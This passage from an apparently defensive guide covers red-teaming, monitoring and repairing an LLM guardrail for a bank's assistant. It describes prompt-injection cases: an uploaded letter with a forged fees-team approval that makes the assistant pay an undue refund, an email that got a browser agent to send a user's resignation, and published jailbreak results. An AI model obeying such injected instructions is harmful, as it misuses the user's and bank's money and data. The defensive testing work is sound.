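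The two levels of access match attackers in the bank's threat model. All six testers get a description of the defences because security engineers have long assumed that an attacker knows how a system works. If the bank's guardrail is safe only while its design stays secret, a former employee who knows the design could compromise it.

A person can invent a new approach, and a program can try hundreds of versions of it overnight. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a non-profit that studies AI security, tested how much human guidance helps. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it ran 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques and 500 combinations guided by experts against each of four models. The random attacks produced 63 universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and 18 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the guided attacks produced 385 and 231, respectively. Neither method found any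 on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

The plan has five automated runs per goal because a single run's result depends heavily on luck. In the experiments by Nasr and colleagues, the search program usually stopped making progress after 100 to 200 queries, so several fresh starts are probably more useful than one long run.

A person should check every attack scored as a success, because adaptive attackers also adapt to the scoring. Nasr and colleagues found that their reinforcement-learning program sometimes earned high scores without achieving the real goal. People also exploited the grader in many of the highest-scoring reports from Anthropic's first bounty, for example by submitting very long answers that earned points for sheer volume.

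The main result is the effort to first bypass, measured in hours for people and queries for programs. The report has to include the testers who never succeeded. Suppose four of the six testers get their first bypass after 3, 6, 11 and 18 hours, and the other two find nothing in 20 hours. The average of the four successes is 9.5 hours, but half of the testers had found nothing after 17 hours. *The Attacker Moves Second* also leaves out failures when it gives a median of 73.5 queries to the first success with Spotlighting on GPT-5 Mini. The search succeeded in only 47% of scenarios, so the median for all of them is more than 800 queries.

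The bank should also report the share of goals that the program achieved within different numbers of queries, such as 10, 100 and 800. An adaptive attacker learns from each failure, so the bank can't calculate these figures from the success rate of a single query, as it could if the queries were independent.

### Estimating what remains undiscovered

Suppose the test produces 40 successful attacks. The team sorts them into families that work in the same way, much as it sorted attacks into implementations, and gets 18. Ten of those families contain only one attack. A statistical method named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing uses these numbers to estimate the probability that the next successful attack will belong to a new family:

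P(new family) ≈ (families seen once) / (successful attacks) = 10/40 = 25%

To see why, we can treat each of the 40 successful attacks in turn as the last to arrive. That attack would have come from a new family only if none of the other 39 belonged to the same family. This is true of ten attacks, so the last success would have come from a new family a quarter of the time.

With only 40 successes, the estimate is rough. If four of the other families contain two attacks each, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 6% to 44%. The estimate also doesn't show how many families are left to find, because the 25% could be one common family that the testers happened to miss or hundreds of rare ones. It covers only successful attempts, so it doesn't give the chance that the next attempt will succeed.

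The method assumes that the next success will come from the same process as the first 40. The way the bank runs its test can easily break that assumption and change the estimate, even if the guardrail stays the same. If the bank pays only for new families, testers will submit one attack from each, and the estimate becomes 18/18, or 100%. If one tester instead submits 60 slight variations of an attack from a family that already has several, the estimate falls to 10/100, or 10%. Removing exact duplicates, as the organisers of the 13-model competition did, doesn't solve this, because changing a single character makes an attack count as new.

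An attacker who changes strategy causes a more serious problem. Suppose all 40 successes came from testers who typed in English. The 25% applies only to the next success from testers who keep typing in English. If someone starts uploading scanned images instead, the next several successes could all belong to new families, and the bank could not have predicted this from the first 40. Adaptive attackers change strategy whenever the old one stops working, so the bank can't use the estimate to predict what they will find.

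The estimate can still help the bank decide how to spend its testing budget. At 25%, the same testers are still finding new kinds of attack and should probably continue. If only one of the 40 successes were in a family of its own, the estimate would be 2.5%, and the bank would learn more by bringing in new testers or trying another channel.

### Without expert testers

A small organisation may have nobody who knows how to attack a language model, but it probably has people who know how customers cheat. The bank's fraud investigators and call-centre staff could spend an afternoon trying to talk a copy of the assistant into giving a refund. Nasr and colleagues recommend that developers also try to break their own defences by hand.

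The organisation can add an automated attacker from one of the open-source tools. It should choose a mode that responds to the assistant's answers, such as PyRIT's multi-turn attacks, because stored prompts would only repeat the fixed test. Even a weak attacker can expose a failure, but a pass against one doesn't show that the guardrail would withstand a stronger attacker.

A bank can also pay outsiders to attack its system. Anthropic paid $95,000 in its first bounty and $55,000 after the public demonstration, but Nasr and colleagues attracted more than 500 people with $20,000. The bank could offer less for a narrower task, on a copy of the system with invented customers and a dummy ledger.

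Buyers can ask a guardrail's vendor for the results of adaptive tests, including who the attackers were, what they could see, how many hours they spent and when they first got past the guardrail. A score on a public benchmark is not a substitute for these results.

Public rankings can help developers choose the model behind the guardrail. FAR.AI put the cost of finding a universal jailbreak at about $58 for Grok 4.5, $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and more than $14,200 for the two models on which it found none. It also published a minimum standard. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) says the standard consists entirely of defences that AI developers already use. FAR.AI describes the standard as a floor because its own attacks combine techniques that are already public. The ranking covers weapons, explosives and cyberattacks, so even a top-ranked model might give a persistent customer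 a refund that the bank doesn't owe.

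## Repeating the tests on a schedule

A test result describes the bank's assistant on the day of the test. The next week, the bank may edit the system prompt or add documents, and the hosting company may change the model. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) warns that a defence that works at launch may weaken after such updates, and recommends treating each model update as a security event. Continuous validation means rerunning tests automatically, on a schedule or whenever the system changes.

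### A schedule for the bank

The bank's tests differ in cost and in what they can find, so the team runs them at different times:

| When | Test | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Before any change to the prompt, model, guardrail or tools goes live | A short set of 60 attacks and 100 legitimate messages | It takes minutes, and a new failure probably comes from that change |
| Every night | All 300 attacks and 1,000 legitimate messages, through the full system | It can find changes that nobody at the bank made |
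| At each new ATLAS release or OWASP edition | New tests for entries that apply to the assistant | ATLAS changes every month |
| Twice a year, and after a major change | Adaptive testing by people | It takes 120 hours of skilled work |

A major change might be a new model or a new tool that can move money.

Other changes that call for a retest are easier to overlook. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes rerunning a frozen test set when the model version, the prompt templates or the ranking of search results changes, and after major updates to the documents. Harry (2026), in *How often should enterprises red team their AI agents?*, also recommends retesting after adding tools, widening permissions or changing the guardrail's own configuration. Even raising a threshold from 0.6 to 0.7 could let dozens of attacks through.

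The short set contains five attacks from each of the 12 tested implementations. Most of these attacks should score close to the threshold, such as 0.62 when the threshold is 0.6, because a small change may let them through. The set also needs a few attacks that score around 0.99, which will get through only if something has gone badly wrong, such as someone disconnecting the guardrail.

The team should also avoid changing two things at once. *AI Assurance* (2026) rates changing the model and prompt at the same time as the riskiest kind of update, and recommends testing each change separately before testing them together.

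### Published recommendations

Scale AI, which sells red-teaming, recommends monthly exercises for high-risk systems and quarterly ones for others. Microsoft's *Establish Recurring AI Red Teaming Validation Cadence* suggests quarterly tests for high-risk agents and twice-yearly ones for lower-risk agents, with extra scans after significant changes. It also promotes the scheduling feature in Microsoft's Foundry platform.

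Neither company gives evidence for its interval. A high-risk assistant would get 12 tests a year under one recommendation and four under the other, though the tests would differ. Scale AI wants human testers to take turns alongside automated attacks, while Microsoft mostly describes automated scans. Harry, writing for the security vendor Akto, prefers to run automated tests on every deployment rather than on a calendar, with a thorough manual exercise once or twice a year.

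Standards and audit guidelines set minimum frequencies. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, requires third parties to test for harmful and out-of-scope outputs at least every three months, according to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*. HITRUST, which publishes a security framework, requires an assessment before an organisation deploys a new model and at least once a year after that. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers* also call for independent audits at least every 12 months. An auditor can easily check a yearly minimum, but if the bank tested only once a year, a new failure could go unnoticed for six months on average.

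Official guidance in China sets intervals for updating test material. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which took effect in November 2025, tells providers to monitor inputs continuously for injection and other attacks, and to have a procedure for repeating safety assessments after important model updates. An appendix of reference methods describes a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, updated monthly. The standard also lists keywords as a way to check users' messages, so the weekly updates could affect a guardrail as well as its tests. But a provider could update its questions monthly and rarely run them. The standard mainly targets services that can influence public opinion, and its English translators at Georgetown University are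 unsure how far China can enforce the stricter parts.

Some companies describe continuous testing. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that tests the company's Atlas web browser, which is unrelated to MITRE ATLAS. The attacker proposes an injection, uses a simulator to see how the browser's agent would respond, and revises the attack. One of its attacks was an email that made the agent send the user's resignation to the CEO when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against such attacks and released it to all users. This work is good evidence that continued searching can find new attacks. However, OpenAI doesn't report success rates from before or after the update, and its attacker can read the agent's private reasoning, which the bank's testers can't do with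 a rented model.

The customer-service company ASAPP uses Promptfoo to test for more than 50 types of vulnerability and tracks the attack success rate for each model update, according to Help Net Security's *ASAPP expands adversarial testing for enterprise AI systems*. That is closer to the bank's situation, but the announcement contains no results.

### What repetition finds

A regression is a failure in something that used to work. The overall bypass rate can hide one. Suppose that 15 of the bank's 300 attacks get past the guardrail before an update, and a different 15 get past it afterwards. The bypass rate is 5% both times, but the update has opened 15 new holes. *RADE* (2026) proposes a measure that would reveal this:

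D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

Here g_old(x) and g_new(x) are the outcomes of the old and new versions for the same request x, such as answering or refusing. In the example, 30 of the 300 outcomes changed, so D is 10%. Half of these changes are improvements, but the team now knows which 30 attacks to look at. *RADE* points out that D misses any change in the content of an answer if the type of outcome stays the same. Some outcomes also change by chance, so the bank should run the old version twice to see how large D is without an update.

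Repeating tests can also reveal changes that a model provider hasn't announced. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports 37 suspected changes on 29 of 189 hosted model endpoints (the addresses to which customers' software sends requests). The researchers sent hourly requests to the endpoints for more than four months and recorded the probabilities that each model gave to possible next words. They had no independent record to confirm the changes. Two providers, Lambda and Nebius AI, said they could not share details, though Nebius AI added that it makes changes regularly.

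Such a change doesn't mean that a model has become easier to attack. But the paper puts the cost of this tracking at $0.14 a year, so the bank could check every hour and run the full attack set whenever it detected a change. Many providers don't reveal the probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that works without them. It uses prompts for which two next words are almost equally likely, so even a tiny change to the model alters how often each word appears.

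It's easy to mistake chance variation for an unannounced change by the provider. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4 for a database function that passed every test one day and failed one the next. They suggest that Anthropic had changed something, but they also found that identical prompts could pass in one run and fail in another, so chance could explain the result just as well.

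The bank usually causes configuration faults itself. A software release might reset the guardrail's threshold to its default, or a redesigned upload page might send documents to the model without passing them through the guardrail. Running attacks through the full system every night can catch both faults.

### Intermittent failures

Some attacks work only occasionally. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, using 20 combinations of random seed and temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. A grader labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts got more than one label. Even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely word, 5% to 12% of the prompts changed labels over five runs. The grader caused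 some of those changes, and many of the unstable prompts asked for copyrighted text, where the right answer is less clear.

Larsen recommends one run at temperature zero, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. That is reasonable for finding a model's usual response, but not for catching a rare one. If an attack succeeds in 2% of runs, the probability of catching it at least once in 30 independent nightly runs is

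1 − 0.98³⁰ = 45%

The bank would miss it in more than half of such months. With five tries a night, the probability rises to 95%.

The calculation assumes that failures happen at random. Suppose the guardrail times out when the website is busy, and the bank's software then lets messages through unchecked. A nightly test at three in the morning would miss this failure even after a year. The team should run the test at different times, including some of the busiest hours.

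### How long a failure goes unnoticed

If an attack that the guardrail always stopped starts to get through every time, beginning at a random moment, weekly testing finds it after 3.5 days on average and daily testing after half a day. The dishonest customer, who makes 30 tries a day, would have about 105 tries before the weekly test and 15 before the daily one. These figures assume that someone reads the results promptly. If nobody looks at Friday night's run until Monday, the bank loses most of the benefit of testing daily.

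For an attack that succeeds only 2% of the time, the number of tries matters more than the interval between runs. With one try a night, the attack would first succeed after about 50 days on average, and with one try a week, after nearly a year. But with seven tries in each weekly run, it would also first succeed after about 50 days.

Testing more often does nothing for the implementations that the team left out. If failures were equally likely across the bank's 30 implementations, 60% of them would fall in the 18 that the team doesn't test, and no schedule would ever find them. Switching from weekly to daily runs finds the other 40% three days sooner. Adding tests for three more implementations would cut the share that the bank can't find from 60% to 50%, which is probably a better use of the team's time. (The 60% applies to failures that affect a single implementation. If someone switches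 the whole guardrail off, any of the tests can reveal it.)

### Alarm thresholds for noisy results

Test results vary from night to night, so the bank has to decide how bad a night's results must be before someone investigates. Chishti and colleagues warn that strict thresholds can cause too many false alarms and lenient ones can hide regressions.

Suppose each of the 300 attacks has a 1% chance of achieving its goal against the full system on an ordinary night, independently of the others. On average, three will succeed each night. An update then doubles each attack's chance to 2%.

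| Successful attacks needed for an alarm | False alarms in 30 ordinary nights | Chance of an alarm on any one night after the update |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 11 | 85% |
| 7 or more | 1 | 39% |
| 9 or more | 0.1 | 15% |

None of these thresholds is very good, because one night provides too little evidence. Adding up evidence over several nights works better, but repeating a test makes a false alarm more likely. If the bank runs a statistical test with a 5% chance of a false alarm independently on 30 nights, the chance of at least one false alarm is 79%.

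*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) monitors hosted models with e-values, which allow repeated checking. The score starts at 1, and its average stays at or below 1 as long as nothing has changed. The probability that it ever reaches 20 by chance is then at most one in 20, however often it is checked.

The bank could do the same with its nightly counts. Each night, it would multiply the score by the probability of that night's result at a 2% success rate, divided by its probability at a 1% rate. Three successes multiply the score by about 0.4, and six multiply it by about 3.2. Three nights in a row with six successes each would take the score from 1 to about 34, enough to raise an alarm. A long run of ordinary nights pushes the score close to zero and makes it slow to react, so the bank would have to restart it regularly. Each restart adds a new false-alarm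 risk of at most 5%.

The team should count a newly successful attack as a bypass even if it fails when rerun. Software developers often rerun a failed test and ignore the failure if the second run passes. This habit is dangerous with attacks, because one that succeeds 2% of the time will fail on the second run 98% of the time. The team should still rerun the attack many times to find out how often it works.

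### Ageing tests

A fixed test set becomes less useful over time. *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety evaluation, gives three reasons: developers fix the weaknesses that the old prompts exposed, the prompts leak into training data, and attackers invent new methods. As a result, the system looks safe on the old test.

*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) describes an automated search for attacks on four generations of Google's Gemma models. Attacks that worked on one generation worked on another only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time. A tester who reran the successful Gemma 2 attacks on Gemma 3 would have seen nearly all of them fail and might have concluded that the new model was safer. Yet fresh searches succeeded 33.7% of the time against Gemma 3 and 19.0% against Gemma 2. The study included only three searches per model and tested models rather than guardrails,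 but Gemma 3 did worse than Gemma 2 in all three.

The bank can't rely on its old attacks after replacing its model or guardrail, so the schedule calls for adaptive testing after a major change.

*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) argues that security benchmarks should work like a consumer price index, which tracks a basket of goods that changes as people's shopping changes. Statisticians often price the old and new baskets side by side for a while so that the switch doesn't look like inflation. The bank can do the same by running both its old and new attacks for a month and reporting the results separately. If the guardrail still stops 99% of the old attacks but only 80% of the new ones, the team can see that the tests got harder and the guardrail didn't get worse. *RADE* also recommends testing each update on both a permanent set and a fresh one.

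### Dashboards that stay green

After 90 nights without a bypass, the bank's dashboard could truthfully show 27,000 blocked attacks, but these are the same 300 attacks sent 90 times. If the guardrail always gives the same verdict on the same message, the team learned nothing about its bypass rate after the first night, and the upper bound is still somewhere between 1% and 22%. By the rule of three, an upper bound of about 0.01% would require 27,000 independent attacks.

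A better dashboard would show how many of the attacks are less than three months old and when the team last added a new implementation. It could also include a run against a copy of the assistant with the guardrail switched off. The tests in that run should fail every night, and if they start to pass, the tests themselves have stopped working.

The nightly test setup can also differ from what customers use. The test account may have special permissions, and the test copy of the assistant may have an older configuration than the live one. The team can check for this by sending a few attacks to the live assistant from an account with no money in it.

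The attacks may be unrealistic too. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) found that real jailbreak attempts were no more complex than ordinary conversations, even in communities devoted to jailbreaking. A guardrail could therefore do well on a test set full of elaborate templates by recognising odd-looking text, yet let simpler attempts through. The paper also suggests that human ingenuity limits how complex jailbreaks become, which is less reassuring now that attackers can use programs to search for them. The study may also have missed attempts that were too subtle to recognise.

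### Monitoring live traffic

Live monitoring reveals attacks that the bank's own testers did not think of. OpenAI says it can feed techniques it observes in real attacks into its automated testing, and the bank's team could turn each new kind of attack in its logs into 25 variants for the nightly set. Monitoring also gives quick warning of some faults. If the guardrail normally blocks about 1,000 messages a day and suddenly blocks none, someone has probably disconnected it. If it blocks 5,000, the bank may be facing a wave of attacks or a new problem with false positives.

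The bank has to monitor what the assistant does as well as whether it is running. *AI Assurance* gives the example of a travel assistant told to recommend non-stop flights first. After an unannounced model update, it occasionally ignores the instruction. Nothing crashes or slows down, so a monitor that tracks only errors and delays shows no problem.

But monitoring doesn't show how many attacks the guardrail misses. In the earlier example of 100,000 messages a day, the guardrail caught 95 attacks and let five through. The bank can count the 95 once staff have reviewed the alarms, but the other five are among the 98,906 messages that the guardrail allowed. If the number of confirmed attacks falls from 95 to 60, there may be fewer attacks, or the guardrail may be missing more of them.

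Reading a sample of the allowed messages helps only a little. If staff read 1,000 of them at random, they have about a 5% chance of seeing at least one of the five attacks. If they find none, there could still be almost 300 missed attacks a day, by the rule of three. They might also fail to recognise an attack, especially when the harmful line is invisible in the document.

A second detector can help estimate how many attacks the guardrail misses, but only if the two detectors miss attacks independently. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them, and check how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose the guardrail finds 95 real attacks, a second detector finds 80, and 76 of those are the same. The estimated total is 95 × 80 / 76 = 100. Together the detectors found 99 different attacks, so they appear to have missed only one.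 But two classifiers trained on similar data probably miss many of the same attacks. If neither can read scanned images, there could be 50 more attacks in scanned images that day and the estimate would still be 100.

The bank can count the missed refund attacks that succeeded by checking each day's ledger against the fees it actually charged, but this method doesn't work for leaked documents.

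## Repairing a bypass and deciding what to rely on

A daily check of the ledger finds a £45 refund to a customer who had paid no fee. According to the logs, he uploaded a letter of complaint with an extra paragraph laid out as a note from the bank's fees team. The note claimed that the team had already approved the refund, and the assistant paid it.

### Finding the layer that failed

Before looking for the cause, the bank should send all refunds to staff for approval and search the ledger for earlier cases. Security specialists from Amazon's cloud business and the SANS Institute, a training organisation, suggest measuring "attack surface minutes", which is how long attackers can exploit a weakness before a control contains it (reported in Help Net Security, *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*, 2026). Staff approval can end that period within the hour, even if the repair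 takes weeks.

The team then sends the same letter through a copy of the system 20 times, and 14 of the runs end in a refund. The team needs this rate to judge a repair later. If an attack worked 70% of the time before the repair, five failed attempts in a row afterward are good evidence that the repair worked, because an unrepaired system would block all five only 0.2% of the time. If the attack worked only 10% of the time, an unrepaired system would block all five 59% of the time, and the team would need 29 failed attempts in a row to bring that chance below 5%.

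The logs also show what each layer did:

| Layer | What it did with the letter |
|---|---|
| Text extraction | Passed on the full text |
| Input guardrail | Gave it a score of 0.41 and let it through, because the threshold is 0.6 |
| Model | Took the note for a decision by the bank |
| Guardrail on tool calls | Confirmed that the account was the customer's own, and had no rule about fees |
| Refund program | Paid the amount in the tool call without looking up the fee |

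The refund program was the only layer that could have checked whether the bank had charged a fee. The input guardrail let the attack through, but it could examine only the letter's text, and a genuine letter from the fees team might contain the same words.

Next, the team looks for related attacks by changing one feature at a time. The attack still works when the note appears to come from a branch manager, when the customer types it into the chat box, and when it is in Polish. It fails when the note contains a refund request but no claim that anyone has approved a refund. The system's weakness is therefore that it accepts false claims of approval. The team writes 60 attacks that use such a claim, gives the engineers 20 to work with, and keeps the other 40 for the retest.

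Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Hacks Agents*, recommend recording each attack along with why it works and what condition it depends on. If a stored attack later fails, a tester who kept only its text can't tell whether the weakness is gone or only that particular attack has stopped working. At the bank, the condition is that the refund program relies on the model to decide whether a refund is due.

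### Blocking the wording

An engineer could write a rule in ten minutes that blocks any document containing the note's key sentence. The rule would stop the original letter every time, so the test for that letter would pass. But suppose the team also runs the 40 attacks it held back, and 37 still get through because only three contain that sentence. An attacker could get past the rule by changing a few words.

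In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C warns against this kind of filter for the same reason. He is a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which published the article in December 2025.

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), a theoretical paper, offers a way to estimate how much slower it is to repair one attack at a time. It uses the term "patch region" for a family of attacks that a single repair can stop. Suppose that 100 attacks work against a system, that they fall into ten regions of ten, and that each round of testing finds one of the 100 at random. If each repair stops only the attack that the testers found, they will keep finding attacks that they have already dealt with. When one working attack is left, it takes 100 rounds on average to find it. The expected total is

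100 × (1/100 + 1/99 + … + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 519 rounds

If each repair stops a whole region, the total is 10 × (1/10 + 1/9 + … + 1), or about 29 rounds. Even if only half of the repairs clear their region, the total is about 59. Real attackers don't pick at random, and nobody has a complete list of the attacks that work, so these numbers only illustrate the size of the difference.

### Choosing a repair

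The bank has four options:

| Repair | Time needed | What it stops | Cost to customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule against the wording | Minutes | Attacks that use the phrase | Small, unless honest letters use it too |
| A lower threshold | Minutes | Anything that scores above the new threshold | High, because many honest messages have similar scores |
| Retraining the guardrail | A day to two weeks | Attacks that resemble the new training examples | Small, if those examples include honest look-alikes |
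| A refund program that looks up the fee | Days or weeks | Any refund of a fee that the bank never charged | Staff have to handle the refunds that the program can't verify |

A threshold of 0.4 would have caught the letter, which scored 0.41, but not a reworded version that scored 0.38. If that threshold also raised the false positive rate from 1% to 6%, the guardrail would wrongly block about 5,000 more messages a day out of 100,000.

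Detectors have blocked legitimate work in published tests too. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that in the banking tasks of the AgentDojo benchmark, an agent under attack completed 78% of its legitimate tasks without a defence and 34% with an injection detector. Some loss is unavoidable, because a detector that blocks a bill containing an injection also prevents the customer from paying it. But *AgentDojo* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, found that its detector reduced task completion even without an attack, because it raised too many false alarms.

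Retraining can stop a much wider range of attacks, depending on the examples. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) gave several defences one example of each of six jailbreak strategies. A language model then generated up to 1,000 similar jailbreaks per strategy for the defences to learn from. Pattern-matching rules and a retrained Llama Guard both cut the success rate of new attacks from the same strategies more than 15-fold. The rules did noticeably worse than the retrained Llama Guard against variants that changed the strategy.

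Most of the improvement came from the generated examples. When Peng and colleagues retrained the guardrail on repeated copies of the observed jailbreaks alone, 12% of attacks succeeded on average. When they used the full set of generated variants, about 1.3% succeeded. The same increase in examples only halved the success rate against the rules. Retraining barely raised the refusal rate for ordinary users, perhaps partly because the researchers trained the guardrail on the same kind of harmless messages they used to measure that rate.

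Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe a faster version of this process at Sangfor, a Chinese technology company. When Sangfor's staff confirm a new threat, its system generates about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless, and retrains the guardrail. This takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. If the threat is a new harmful topic, such as help with gambling, all the harmless examples are on the same topic, so the guardrail can't succeed by blocking every mention of it. Sangfor says the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats in two months without engineers taking over. These are all the company's own figures. Each round starts from at least 30 examples, so the bank would need more than its one letter.

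However, retraining can't fully solve the bank's problem. If a forged letter and a genuine one have identical text, a classifier that sees only the text will give both the same score.

The refund program can avoid this problem by accepting only a fee's reference number from the model, instead of an account and an amount. The program checks that the bank charged this fee to the logged-in customer, that the refund policy allows it to be returned, and that nobody has refunded it already. It takes the amount from the bank's own records. A forged approval no longer matters, because the program doesn't rely on approvals in documents. Mao and colleagues tested a set of repairs that each removed the condition an attack depended on. The repairs lowered the attack success rate on a benchmark for coding agents by 41 percentage points, and did 14 points better than the strongest general-purpose defence.

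The bank should probably keep staff approval until the new refund program is ready, and use the 20 attacks in the next retraining. It should leave the threshold unchanged.

### Retesting and closing the case

After the change, the team runs the original letter 30 times and each of the 40 unseen attacks several times. It also reruns the usual 300, in case the repair has broken something else. The legitimate messages for the retest should include genuine letters from the fees team and questions from customers whose refunds staff have approved, to check that the assistant will still discuss those letters.

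Suppose none of the attacks produces a forbidden refund. The input guardrail hasn't changed yet, so it still lets them through. The attack success rate has fallen to zero, but the bypass rate is the same. The team can close the refund problem, but should keep the bypass on record as an open weakness. If the bank later gives the assistant a tool for raising overdraft limits, a forged approval could work there.

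Finally, the team adds 25 variants of the attack to the nightly set. For each variant, the test checks both the guardrail's verdict and the ledger. The team also adds the false claim of approval to the bank's list of implementations, which grows from 30 to 31, and it now tests 13 of them.

### Assuming that the next attack will get through

The repair worked because it didn't depend on recognising the attack. OWASP's 2026 guide recommends designing the whole system this way. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP wants developers to assume attackers will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, which separates the developer's instructions from other text, and to limit what the model may do and what its outputs can reach. Invicti quotes the guide's aim: "when the model is fooled – and it will be – nothing important breaks". This means giving the model fewer tools, with fewer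 functions and narrower permissions.

The NCSC article gives a technical reason for this advice. NIST's comparison of prompt injection with SQL injection accurately describes how the attack works, but David C argues that it can mislead people about the remedy. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. They can't do that with an LLM, so he calls it an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. He recommends limits that don't depend on an LLM, and adds that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, an LLM may be the wrong tool for it.

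In May 2026, the NCSC and five other agencies, from the US, Australia, Canada and New Zealand, published joint guidance on AI agents (CISA, 2026). The Canadian edition, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, 2026), tells organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. According to Biometric Update, the guidance also advises putting resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until security practices mature. The bank's assistant is hard to reconcile with this advice because, although limits could make small refunds a low-risk task, account data is sensitive however the bank protects it.

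Strict limits can make an assistant much less useful. Under one proposal, which David C describes as attractively simple, an LLM's privileges drop to those of anyone whose text it reads. If a customer uploaded a removal firm's quotation, the assistant could then do only what the bank would let the firm do. This would prevent the firm from stealing her data, but it would also prevent the assistant from paying the firm's bill for her. The Record reports that the proposal's author acknowledged it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". Neither David C nor the agencies' summary recommendations quantify this loss, so the bank should measure how many legitimate tasks fail under each limit, as it does for the guardrail.

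### Capping refunds

The bank adds two limits to the refund program: no refund above £50, and no more than 20 refunds a day across the whole service. The most it can lose to improper refunds is then

20 × £50 = £1,000 a day

This holds whatever the bypass rate is. None of the 300 attacks succeeded, which put the upper bound on that rate somewhere between 1% and 22%, but the bank no longer needs a more precise bound for refunds.

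The limit has to be in the program that makes the payments. If it were only in the system prompt, an attacker could get the model to ignore it. It also has to cover all customers together, because a limit of 20 refunds per customer would allow a criminal with 50 accounts to take £50,000 a day. The program must also prevent two simultaneous requests from both counting as the twentieth refund.

A loss of £1,000 a day would add up to £365,000 in a year if nobody noticed, so the system should alert someone when refunds reach the daily limit. On busy days, honest customers will have to wait for staff once the assistant has made 20 refunds. A fraudster could use up the 20 refunds on purpose, but the bank can make this harder by allowing each customer only one automatic refund a day.

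The cap also means that lowering the threshold to 0.4 isn't worthwhile. It would save at most £1,000 a day in refunds and block about 5,000 more honest messages a day, a saving of at most 20p per blocked message. The saving is even smaller now that the program looks up the fee.

### Restricting access to account data

A similar cap wouldn't work for account data, because a limit of 20 disclosures a day would still allow 20 serious breaches. A single answer can reveal a customer's whole statement, and the bank can't take it back as it could reverse a payment.

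The bank therefore has to restrict what the model can obtain. The guidance that Help Net Security describes recommends applying the user's own permissions when the system retrieves data, before any of it reaches the model. At the bank, the program that fetches statements should take the customer's identity from her login and ignore any account number that the model supplies. Even an attacker who completely controls the model can't get another customer's statement through that program, because it returns only the logged-in customer's data.

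This doesn't protect a customer from an instruction hidden in a document that she uploads herself. The model is allowed to read her statement, and the instruction could tell it to send the statement elsewhere. The guidance warns against one agent combining access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. The bank's assistant needs the first two, so the bank should remove the third. It can replace the free-text reference field on refunds with a fixed phrase, give the assistant no email tool, and stop the web page from loading links that the model writes.

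Internal documents need separate treatment because every customer's assistant searches the same store. OWASP's guide, as quoted by Invicti, advises developers to treat nothing in the model's context as secret. The bank should keep passwords and confidential fraud rules out of the shared store.

### Harms that depend only on the text

If the assistant explains how to commit check fraud, the harm is in the answer itself. Capping payments or restricting database queries would not prevent it, and the model may have learned the method in training. The same is true of dangerous financial advice and abusive replies. *AgentDojo* gives another example, in which an injection in a hotel listing makes the model always recommend that hotel. The agent does what the user asked and calls no forbidden tool, but its recommendation is corrupted.

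The guardrail and its tests matter much more for these harms. The bank should concentrate its adaptive testing on them, and hold each answer until the output guardrail has checked it. It could also reduce the number of answers that need a judgement by having the assistant respond to questions about debt or suspected fraud with text that bank staff have written and approved.

How much the bank can rely on quick repairs depends on how much damage one bad answer can do. Peng and colleagues expect rapid repair to work best when each failure does little harm, or when an attacker needs a long series of answers. If an assistant occasionally recommends the wrong brand of tea, the repair can wait for the next retraining. If a single answer could cause serious harm, even a repair the next day would come too late. The bank should send questions to a person on any subject where it can't accept even one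 wrong answer.

### Questions for a supplier

A buyer or auditor can put these questions to a supplier who claims to have tested a guardrail against OWASP and ATLAS:

1. Which OWASP edition and which ATLAS release did you use, and who decided which test belongs to which entry? The supplier should be able to explain its labels.
2. How many implementations of each technique did you test, and which ones did you know about but leave out?
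3. Did you test the guardrail alone or in a complete system? If the buyer's customers upload documents, some of the attacks should have arrived in documents.
4. How many attacks got past the guardrail, how many achieved their goal, and who or what judged them? The supplier should also say how it counted time-outs.
5. How many legitimate messages did the guardrail block at the same threshold, and where did those messages come from? The buyer should then repeat this test on its own traffic.
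6. Who has attacked the guardrail adaptively, what could they see, and how long did the first bypass take?
7. What was your last serious bypass, and how did the repaired guardrail do on related attacks that your engineers hadn't seen? A supplier who can show only that the original attack now fails may have blocked the wording.
8. How quickly do you release repairs, and will you tell us before an update changes the scores? The buyer needs time to rerun its own tests.
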